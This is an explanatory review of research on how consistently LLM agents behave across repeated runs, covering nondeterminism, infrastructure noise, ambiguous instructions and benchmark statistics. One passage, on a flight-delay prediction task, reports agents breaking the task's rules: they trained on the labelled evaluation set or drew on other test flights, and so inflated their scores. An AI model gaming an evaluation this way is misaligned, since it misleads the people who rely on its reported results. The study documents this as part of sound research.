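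The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is less convincing because it relies on the overall score. Robustness makes up a third of that score and was already high for the older models, so it had little room to rise. Predictability makes up another third and partly measures accuracy. For example, if an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its accuracy. The top and bottom agents in the tracker's ranking have overall scores of 0.87 and 0.69, and predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference. The researchers accept that their choice of measures is subjective and suggest that users reweight or drop parts that don't suit them. The slow rise in the overall score therefore can't show whether consistency follows from capability.

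The relationship is clearer in the tracker's separate scores, where accuracy and outcome consistency have a correlation of about 0.8 among the 12 agents with an average accuracy above 40%. Including the three weakest agents halves the correlation, because an agent that fails almost everything also looks consistent. Part of the correlation is built into the formula, since the lowest possible consistency score rises with accuracy above 50%. Users still benefit, because the more accurate agents do give the same result more often. But they are not noticeably more consistent in the order of their actions, since that correlation is close to zero among the same 12 agents.

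Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a closer link between accuracy and consistent behaviour. Four models each made ten attempts at each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The agents ran at a temperature of 0.7 and had three tools, for searching, retrieving a passage and submitting an answer. Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions. In a further test, the models made five attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using only a command line, and Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied relative to its mean.

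| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Variation in steps, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 46.8% |

The two most accurate models were also the most consistent. Of the other two, Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemini but less consistent. For SWE-bench Verified, Mehta gives success rates for only ten tasks and three models: 58% for Claude, 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama. The three models rank in the same order on consistency.

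Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the 15 models on the Princeton tracker show no such link for the order of actions. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. With three tools and a fixed set of passages, a capable model can often go straight to the answer, so a varied path is more likely to mean that the model is struggling. Many GAIA questions can be answered by several good routes.

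### Do varied paths do harm?

Rabanser and colleagues include trajectory consistency in their score because varied actions make an agent harder to audit and its failures harder to predict. If a coding agent edits the login form first in one run and writes the tests first in another, a reviewer has to check each run separately, even if both end in the same working code. In their appendix, they agree that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time and an agent that always follows one route may adapt less well to obstacles. They advise leaving trajectory consistency out of the average in such cases.

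The way the Princeton team computes the trajectory scores strengthens this objection. If only successful runs count, the variation that lowers the score did not stop the agent from succeeding. It may still matter to an auditor or to someone who pays by the token, but it is not evidence that the agent is unreliable at the task.

Mehta found that models were less accurate on questions where their paths varied more. Accuracy was between 82% and 87% on questions where a model used at most two distinct sequences in ten runs, and between 41% and 65% where it used four or more. Hard questions probably cause both the variation and the errors, so Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by how often all four models answered each question correctly. The link between the number of sequences and accuracy then remained strong for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49), became weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16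 each), and disappeared for Claude.

A smaller experiment by Mehta comes closer to testing whether variety itself affects accuracy. Four models answered the same 20 questions five times at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average number of distinct sequences from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude, from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini and from 2.3 to 3.3 for Llama, but their accuracy stayed the same. GPT-5 barely changed on either measure. GPT-4o, an older model that Mehta tested separately, was nine points more accurate at temperature 0, so the extra randomness can reduce accuracy for some models. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the results suggest that varied paths mostly result from difficulty and seldom cause failure.

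Disagreement between runs can still warn that an answer may be wrong. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%, but 45% of the questions went unanswered. Claude and Llama gained similarly, but Gemini hardly at all. Answering every question by majority vote among three runs added at most two percentage points. Agreement between runs also identified failures better than the models' own confidence ratings, which were nearly useless for this.

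Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two paths and its most common answer was marked wrong. These cases accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. A more consistent agent's mistakes can thus be harder to catch, because rerunning the agent tends to repeat them. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. Mehta estimates that this was true of about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on the hardest questions.

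The harm also depends on what counts as a different path. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs with tools that always return the same output for the same request. Many runs counted as distinct sequences used mostly the same tools with minor reordering. Similarity between tool sequences was strongly associated with correctness (an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations), but this too may partly reflect task difficulty. Scores from ten runs were also noisy, with a split-half reliability of 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two halves of the runs agree perfectly. The Princeton scores come from five runs per task, so differences on a single task deserve little weight, even if averages over many tasks are more stable.

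### From the same task to different tasks

So far, consistency has meant agreement between runs of one task. Users often want to predict how an agent will handle the next task from the ones they have seen it handle. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, treat this consistency across tasks as a separate property. An agent could behave in much the same way each time it runs a given task and still have no recognisable approach across tasks.

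One study analysed 9,191 recorded runs by six coding agents. For each run, it computed 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of steps spent on searching or editing, and how often errors occurred. It then trained a program to predict from these features whether a run had succeeded, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which gave a list of 12 contributions for each run. The consistency score is the average similarity between these lists, computed once over all of an agent's runs and once over repeated runs of the same task.

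| Agent's model | Similarity across tasks | Similarity within a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 38% |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 15% |

The sixth agent, built on GPT-4o, scored 0.81 across tasks with a success rate of 25%, almost the same as Llama 405B's. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that consistency is separable from success, and that the Llama agents are moderately reproducible on one task but vary widely across tasks. They suggest that this resolves an apparent conflict with Mehta's work, since consistency on a single task can follow accuracy even though consistency across tasks does not.

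The distinction is useful, but the figures support it only weakly. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the prediction program, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT-4o agents no longer differed clearly from the Llama agents. The large gap therefore depends on how the program weighs the features. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which may explain part of their low scores, and the GPT-4o result rests on only 116 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored lower for attempts at the same task than for attempts at different tasks, which is odd because attempts at the same task should be at least as alike. The lower same-task score may reflect which 60 of its tasks happened to have three or more attempts.

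The Princeton scores can't detect this kind of inconsistency because they compare only runs of the same task. Agent A has perfect outcome consistency, but a user with a new task still doesn't know whether it is in the half that the agent can solve. A measure of consistency across tasks would be valuable if it helped predict that. Banerjee and Raichura's score can be calculated only after an agent's runs have finished, and they leave open whether behaviour partway through a run could be used to predict failure in time to act.

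## Why identical runs diverge

Two runs of a task start with the same model, harness, instructions and files, so any difference between them has to enter along the way. It can come from five sources:

- The model picks words at random at any temperature above 0.
- Rounding errors differ. They can change which token has the highest score, even at temperature 0.
- The environment changes. A web page, the time of day or a shortage of memory can alter the response to the same action.
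- The instructions are unclear, so the agent may follow a different reasonable reading in each run.
- Several plans are possible. Even on a clear task, the agent may choose a plan that works in one run and a weaker one in the next.

A fully deterministic agent in an unchanging environment would read a vague instruction the same way every time, so unclear instructions and competing plans can't by themselves make two runs differ. But when two readings or two plans are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a token or a screenshot can determine which one the agent follows.

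### How one word can change a plan

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the random choice of words with an invented customer-service agent handling a disputed refund. At temperature 1, the agent's next step is to look up the order 63.7% of the time, pass the case to a human 20.2% of the time, ask the customer a question 14.2% of the time and deny the request 1.9% of the time. Two runs would therefore choose different actions about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% at temperature 0.5.

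The action determines what the model reads next. If the agent looks up the order, the prompt then contains the order's details and the agent may go on to approve the refund, but if it passes the case to a human, its work may be over. Smaller differences can matter too, since a database query for records marked "active" returns a different list from one for records marked "active" or "pending".

The two Paginator runs show the same process in a real agent. Bjarnason and colleagues compared them token by token:

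1. The first 93 tokens are identical. In them, the model restates the task and guesses that the class is in Django's core.
2. The runs split at token 94. After "search", the model in the failed run sets out to find the Paginator class. After "check", the model in the successful run sets out to look at the Django source code.
3. The first command covers only paginator.py in the failed run and the whole django/core directory in the successful one.
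4. The commands return different text, so the model now works from different information.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the early difference led to the opposite outcomes. This is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. The agent in the failed run had the right file and went wrong only when it inserted the new code, and the runs could have diverged again many times before then. To measure the effect of the word, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from just after "search" and "check" in the respective runs and compare the success rates.

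The random draws are easy to repeat because a computer generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, run on an ordinary processor with the same seed and choose the same 40 tokens. But using the same seed doesn't stop a website or database from changing, and some commercial services accept a seed but promise only to try to repeat a result.

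### Different results at temperature 0

Both Paginator runs used temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain why they diverged. They also diverged before the agent had used any tool, which rules out the environment and leaves rounding as the remaining explanation.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and rounds after every addition. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model computes its scores from a huge number of such sums.

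*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier. Each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts.

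When Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that the chip's cores may finish in a different order each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines also sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software is slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test to do what normally takes 26.

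Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. On one computer setup, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The researchers ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics contest, varied most for a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought. Its standard deviation across the setups was 9.15 percentage points, compared with 1.71 for a similar model without long reasoning. A longer text contains more near-ties, and each one is another chance for runs to diverge. AIME exaggerates the variation because it has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one point, although a steady average can hide answers that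 change in opposite directions. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

### Memory limits and crashes

Once an agent starts using tools, its environment can also make identical runs diverge. Live websites change between runs, and evaluators' own machines can cause differences too. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. It tested six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

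Under the strictest limit, the system shut down a run as soon as it exceeded the limit, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the limit cut the errors to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut the errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four. Agents without a limit scored six points higher than agents under the strictest one.

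The extra memory let agents use previously impossible methods. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising the allowance to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points.

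These figures compare averages under different limits, so they don't show how often repeated runs under the same limit disagree. A brief rise in memory use can crash one run but not the next, but errors occurred in at most 5.8% of runs, so crashes can explain only a small part of the inconsistency seen on other benchmarks. They matter more when people compare agents tested by different evaluators. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups match. Its staff have also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when demand is high, but they have not measured this.

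### Repeated runs on a desktop computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several possible causes on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. One strong agent, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It solved about 42% in some runs but not others, nearly twice the roughly 22% it never solved.

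For their other experiments, the researchers ran each task three times under normal conditions and three times with something changed. They used two paired tests, which compare the results on each task before and after the change. Suppose an agent has these results on five tasks:

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
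| 4 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

McNemar's test uses only whether the agent solves a task every time. Let b be the number of tasks that it starts to solve every time, and c the number that it stops solving every time. Here b is 1 (task 2) and c is 1 (task 3), so the net change is zero. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With b = 30 and c = 10, the statistic is 10. With b = 110 and c = 90, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 2 because 200 tasks changed instead of 40.

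The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the size of each change. It leaves out task 1 and ranks the other changes by size, whatever their sign. The three changes of one success share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets rank 2, and the change of two successes gets rank 4. The ranks of the improvements add up to 8 out of a possible 10, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Five tasks are too few for a significant result, but the example shows how the tests can differ. The agent gained 0.6 successes per task on average, and McNemar's test does not reflect this gain because tasks 4 and 5 still fail once.

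The researchers first removed randomness from three smaller open-weight models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software that keeps the order of additions fixed. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three changes were significant. A deterministic agent repeats its mistakes as well as its successes, so the effect may depend on whether the model's most likely path is a good one.

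Even then, runs still disagreed. If they had all agreed, each task would have succeeded three times or never, and pass^3 would have equalled pass@1. Instead, Qwen's pass@1 was 29.3% and its pass^3 was 16.6%. The remaining differences presumably came from the environment, such as a window that opened a moment later and changed a screenshot. Removing one source of variation may therefore achieve little if another is enough to make the runs diverge.

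Agents can also be sensitive to screen changes unrelated to the task. The researchers altered the wallpaper, icons, pointer size, dock position and time zone. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one normal run and two runs on altered desktops. Pass^3 fell significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 61.2% to 55.7%. The drop for GPT-5, from 45.4% to 41.6%, was not significant, and Kimi K2.5's score hardly changed. The researchers call all these changes cosmetic, but a new time zone can alter the date, which may matter for some tasks.

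### How much does ambiguity explain?

Clearer instructions and feedback had larger effects. In one experiment, GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to make the conditions for success explicit. In two others, the agent kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. It received either a bare notice that it had failed or an explanation from a language model that played the user. The table shows pass^3:

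| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after a bare notice | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries after an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that ambiguous instructions make agents less reliable. The gains from rewriting the instructions are large enough to suggest that ambiguity is a main cause, but part of them may come from revealing what the checker tests. GPT-5 had the checker's code when it rewrote the instructions, and it was asked to add any checker requirement that the original instructions left unclear.

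One task clearly asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty checker accepts only three. With a rewritten instruction that asks for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, up from none. Another task asks the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, with details from Google Scholar. The rewritten version gives the address of the profile page, lists the six columns and explains which paper to choose. The agent then had less to find as well as less to guess, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

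The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial, for instance by including the web address the agent was supposed to find. But they reviewed only tasks whose results had changed sharply, so hints with smaller effects may remain.

The machine and Google Scholar tasks also had no inconsistency to explain, because the agent had failed them every time. A better measure of inconsistency is the gap between pass@1 and pass^3, which consists of successful runs on tasks that the agent also failed at least once. Clearer instructions narrowed this gap only from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5, so most of its improvement in pass^3 reflects a higher overall success rate. For Claude, the gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 points. For Kimi, it widened from 15.1 to 17.3, perhaps because the agent began to occasionally solve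 tasks it had never solved before.

The bare notice of failure is a useful control because it doesn't reveal the checker's criteria. It helped GPT-5 and Claude almost as much as clearer instructions did, and it helped Kimi far more than those instructions did. However, retries give the agent up to six chances to pass, and the agent needs a checker to know when to try again. The explanations added another 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi.

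Some explanations resolved real ambiguities, such as whether "Make Times New Roman the default Font" referred to the open document or to all new documents. Others compensated for a bad checker. When a user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", it did, but the checker tested a different setting. The simulated user then named that setting and the exact value the checker required.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", with 15 clearer ones, without rewriting any instructions. Repeated runs of the vague tasks had less similar tool inputs (0.52 against 0.72, where 1 means identical) and tool sequences (0.79 against 0.89). The differences in inputs, unlike those in sequence, had no clear link with failure. Measured on a common scale, clarity of instructions and choice of model each account for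 about 8% of the variation in inputs. The paper claims that clear instructions matter more, but it compares effect sizes on two different scales.

Ambiguity therefore seems to make agents less consistent, but these experiments don't establish that it is a main cause. A cleaner test would have people who had never seen the checkers rewrite the instructions, then measure whether agents became more consistent on tasks that had produced mixed results.

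### Plans taken from earlier runs

Even with clear instructions, an agent may follow a different plan in each run. To prevent this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had each of the smaller models write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then reuse it in every run at temperature 0. Compared with temperature 0 alone, pass^3 rose from 16.6% to 21.9% for Qwen, barely changed for OpenCUA, and fell from 20.5% to 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5. A model may write a bad plan because it has not yet tried the task.

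Plans based on experience helped two of the three larger models. The runs started from the clearer instructions. A language model compared each task's successful and failed runs, then wrote advice and a plan for the next runs. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5% after one round, then slipped to 42.4%, which was no longer a significant gain. Kimi's pass@1 rose by only about one point in either round, so most of its pass^3 improvement came from more consistent runs. This supports varying plans as a cause of inconsistency more directly than the results from rewritten instructions support ambiguity as one.

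With the plans, Claude's pass^3 fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and partly recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that incomplete plans caused the drop, because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects may not appear in the screenshots. The method also relied on the benchmark's checker to separate successful runs from failed ones.

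## Run-to-run noise in coding-agent scores

Developers usually compare coding agents by their benchmark scores, and the leading agents are often only two or three points apart. When someone reruns a benchmark, an agent's score changes much less than its results on individual tasks, because the score is an average over hundreds of tasks. It can still change enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with close scores.

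### How averaging hides inconsistency

Let a round be one run of every task in a benchmark. If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of that task's result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which peaks at 0.25 when pᵢ is one half. If the N tasks vary independently, the score for a whole round has a much smaller variance:

Var(score) = (1/N) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Wang (2025) derives this formula in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Agent B has an even chance on every task, so its score has a standard deviation of 50 points on a single task but 2.2 points (√(0.25/500)) on a benchmark of 500. Two of its rounds would have different outcomes on about 250 tasks, yet their scores would differ by only about 2.5 points on average. Agent A, which always solves the same half, would score exactly 50% every time. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the spread in agent B's score without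 making the agent more consistent.

### Ten rounds of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this spread on real agents. They combined three models with two harnesses and tested each combination at its recommended temperature and at 0. They ran ten rounds of the 500 tasks in each of the 12 configurations, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's best and worst rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A reported gain of two or three points based on single rounds may therefore be due to chance.

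One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with rounds ranging from 31.6% to 37.0%. The standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that any two rounds disagreed on about 22% of the tasks, or roughly 110 of the 500. In a typical set of five runs, the agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it had mixed results on 37%.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents. The standard deviation stayed the same for two and rose for four, although ten rounds are too few to establish a real increase. Temperature 0 also changed the quantity being measured, since DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The average can shift because the model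 may always solve a task it previously solved 60% of the time and never solve one it previously solved 40% of the time.

The trajectories diverged almost immediately. In one harness, the median first difference between two DeepSWE-preview runs was at token 5 with temperature 1 and at token 56 with temperature 0. Across models, the first difference fell within about the first 1% of the trajectory. Most pairs of runs still ended in the same result despite these early differences. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer trajectories to vary more, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

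### A steady index from unsteady tasks

A small benchmark can look stable if its main score averages several measures. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work with a simulated user on 16 programming scenarios, once with a relaxed user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 test points. Tests and other automatic checks decide whether the agent passes each point. A language model also scores the whole trajectory on five qualities, such as how well the agent followed instructions. The benchmark's quality index is the plain average of the pass rate and these five scores.

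The researchers ran an agent built on GLM-5.1 through five rounds. Its index averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, which they take as a sign that the small test set is stable. However, the agent passed only 15 of the 32 points in every round. It failed one point every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

These results can be used to estimate how much the pass rate varies between rounds. If the agent passes a point c times out of five, the estimated variance for that point is c(5 − c)/20. Averaging this over the 32 points, dividing by 32 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for a single round's pass rate. The index varies much less because the pass rate is only one of its six parts. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 points and GPT-5.5 passed 24 in the same harness. If these agents vary as much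 as the GLM-5.1 agent, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Estimating the spread from individual tasks is also far more precise than comparing the scores of a few rounds. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five rounds, the variance of the task-level estimate was about 500 times smaller. Developers who have run only three or five rounds can therefore estimate the spread more precisely if they keep the result of every task.

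### How many rounds a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change improves an agent by Δ points, and each round has a standard deviation of σ. If both versions run n rounds, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level, Δ must be 2.80 times this value (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives

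n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, or 9 rounds of each version. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, or 36 rounds. Bjarnason and colleagues report the same figures. For a 2-point gain, the number ranges from 2 rounds at the smallest σ they observed to 13 at the largest.

| Rounds of each version | Total runs on 500 tasks | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
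|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3.4 points |
| 9 | 9,000 | 2.0 points |
| 36 | 36,000 | 1.0 point |

If the new version really is 2 points better and each version gets one round, the old version will still score higher about 17% of the time.

The risk is greater with few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single round. The whole lead came from one task, where the advantage was 0.300, or 0.06 when averaged over all five. When Jarmak ran three new rounds, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and that task showed no difference. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, reports a gap of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model's grade varied by about 0.025 over three rounds, so the paper treats the gap as noise.

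These calculations apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. A developer who wants to predict success on other software projects faces a second uncertainty, because a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Miller adds the two together. With K runs per task,

Var(score) = (1/N) × [variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K]

With one run per task, the scores of agents A and B have the same total uncertainty. All of agent A's uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating the tasks doesn't reduce it. Agent B's comes entirely from variation between runs, so running each task four times and averaging the results halves the standard deviation of its score.

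Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation. Averaging each task's results over five successive training checkpoints raised the gap between the two versions from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

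### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team that uses an agent for one job can't average results over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with 584 runs of one machine-learning task. The agent receives working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it edits the code to improve the predictions. The researchers score the finished program by its AUC on a million flights that the agent never sees. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original code scores 0.7148.

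The deepest part of the study paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was larger, at 0.0107. Most of this run-to-run variation came from differences in the agents' edits, since retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

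When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. According to the sample-size formula, detecting the widest gap among all six model-harness pairings would take about 20 runs of each pairing. Detecting the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model, 0.0053, would take about 66 runs of each.

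The agents' average gain over the original code, 0.028, was much larger than the differences between agents, and no run that followed the rules scored below the original code. A team could therefore learn from a few runs that these agents improve the program, but not which agent improves it most.

### Choosing the best of several runs

The spread that makes three-run comparisons unreliable also makes it worthwhile to choose among three runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team ran an agent several times, rejected any run that broke the rules, and kept the program that scored best on a separate evaluation set:

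| Attempts | Median score | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raise the median by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. The 5th percentile rises far more than the 95th, so repeated attempts mainly protect against a bad run.

Selection works here because the team's evaluation set of 100,000 labelled flights ranks a pairing's finished programs almost exactly as the hidden flights do. The team only has to rank three programs, each of which it can measure precisely. Ranking two pairings would require estimating each one's average from a few widely scattered runs.

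Runs also need to be checked for rule violations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores in the deep study. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. In five of them, the agent added the labelled evaluation set to its training data. This doubled the amount of labelled data and gave the agent examples from 2006, the same year as the hidden flights, while the permitted training data came from 2005. In the other five, the program calculated features from the whole batch of flights it had to predict, so each prediction could draw on information about the other flights. No agent saw the hidden flights, and the researchers make no claim about intent.

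A team that chose by score alone would often pick one of these runs. At a rate of 10 in 312, about 9% of sets of three attempts and 28% of sets of ten would contain at least one such run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting these runs before ranking the rest, or preventing the first violation by letting agents request a score without seeing the evaluation labels. Their check traced how each finished program used its data, so it could miss kinds of rule-breaking they did not anticipate.

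The gains also shrank when the researchers tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the original code fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of 446 rule-following programs did worse than the original. The benefit of choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The original code scored slightly higher on 2007 flights than on 2006 ones, so the later flights were not simply harder to predict. The researchers did not test what caused the drop, but some of the improvements were probably specific to 2006, because the agents had tuned their programs on that year's flights.

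The spread between runs shrank to 0.0060, but the gap between pairings shrank even more, to 0.0021. Detecting that gap would take about 130 runs of each pairing. These numbers come from only one task and may be quite different for others.

### What repeated runs cost

Bjarnason and colleagues accept that the cost of this much testing is a real concern, especially for universities. Their two locally hosted models used about 3,500 GPU-hours for 40,000 runs, so comparing two similar agents over nine rounds each would take roughly 800 GPU-hours. A developer who only needs to detect large differences needs far fewer rounds. For example, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one of their harnesses and 34.9% in the other, a gap that a single round in each would have revealed.

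*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) offers a cheaper design for developers who test changes often. It uses published results to select tasks on which a single run predicts the full benchmark score well, and it gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. Conn applied it to DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks (not the DeepSWE-preview model). The published comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with four runs per task, cost $3,063.63. Conn projects that one run of nine selected tasks by each model would have detected the difference for $113.08.

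But Conn chose that pair because the difference was large, at 20 points. In a separate case study, Conn revised an agent's instructions and compared the first and final versions with one run of each on eight tasks. The final version cost 58% less overall and was cheaper on every task, which is unlikely to be chance. It scored 5.9 points higher, but the standard error was also 5.9 points, so the test couldn't show whether the agent had improved at the work.

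For a fixed number of runs, testing new tasks usually makes a score more precise than repeating the same ones. In Miller's formula, adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, while repeating tasks reduces only the part due to run-to-run noise. Repeats make sense when no more suitable tasks exist, or when the developer needs pass^k or outcome consistency, which can't be measured with one run per task. Scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard are generally averages over several rounds, according to Epoch AI.

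Running an agent several times and keeping the best result is much cheaper than ranking agents. At the list prices in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, three attempts at the flight task cost about $2 and ten cost about $8, not counting the time to check them for rule-breaking. Ranking pi against OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash would take 113 runs of each, or about $116. A team that only wants a better program would gain little from spending the extra $114.

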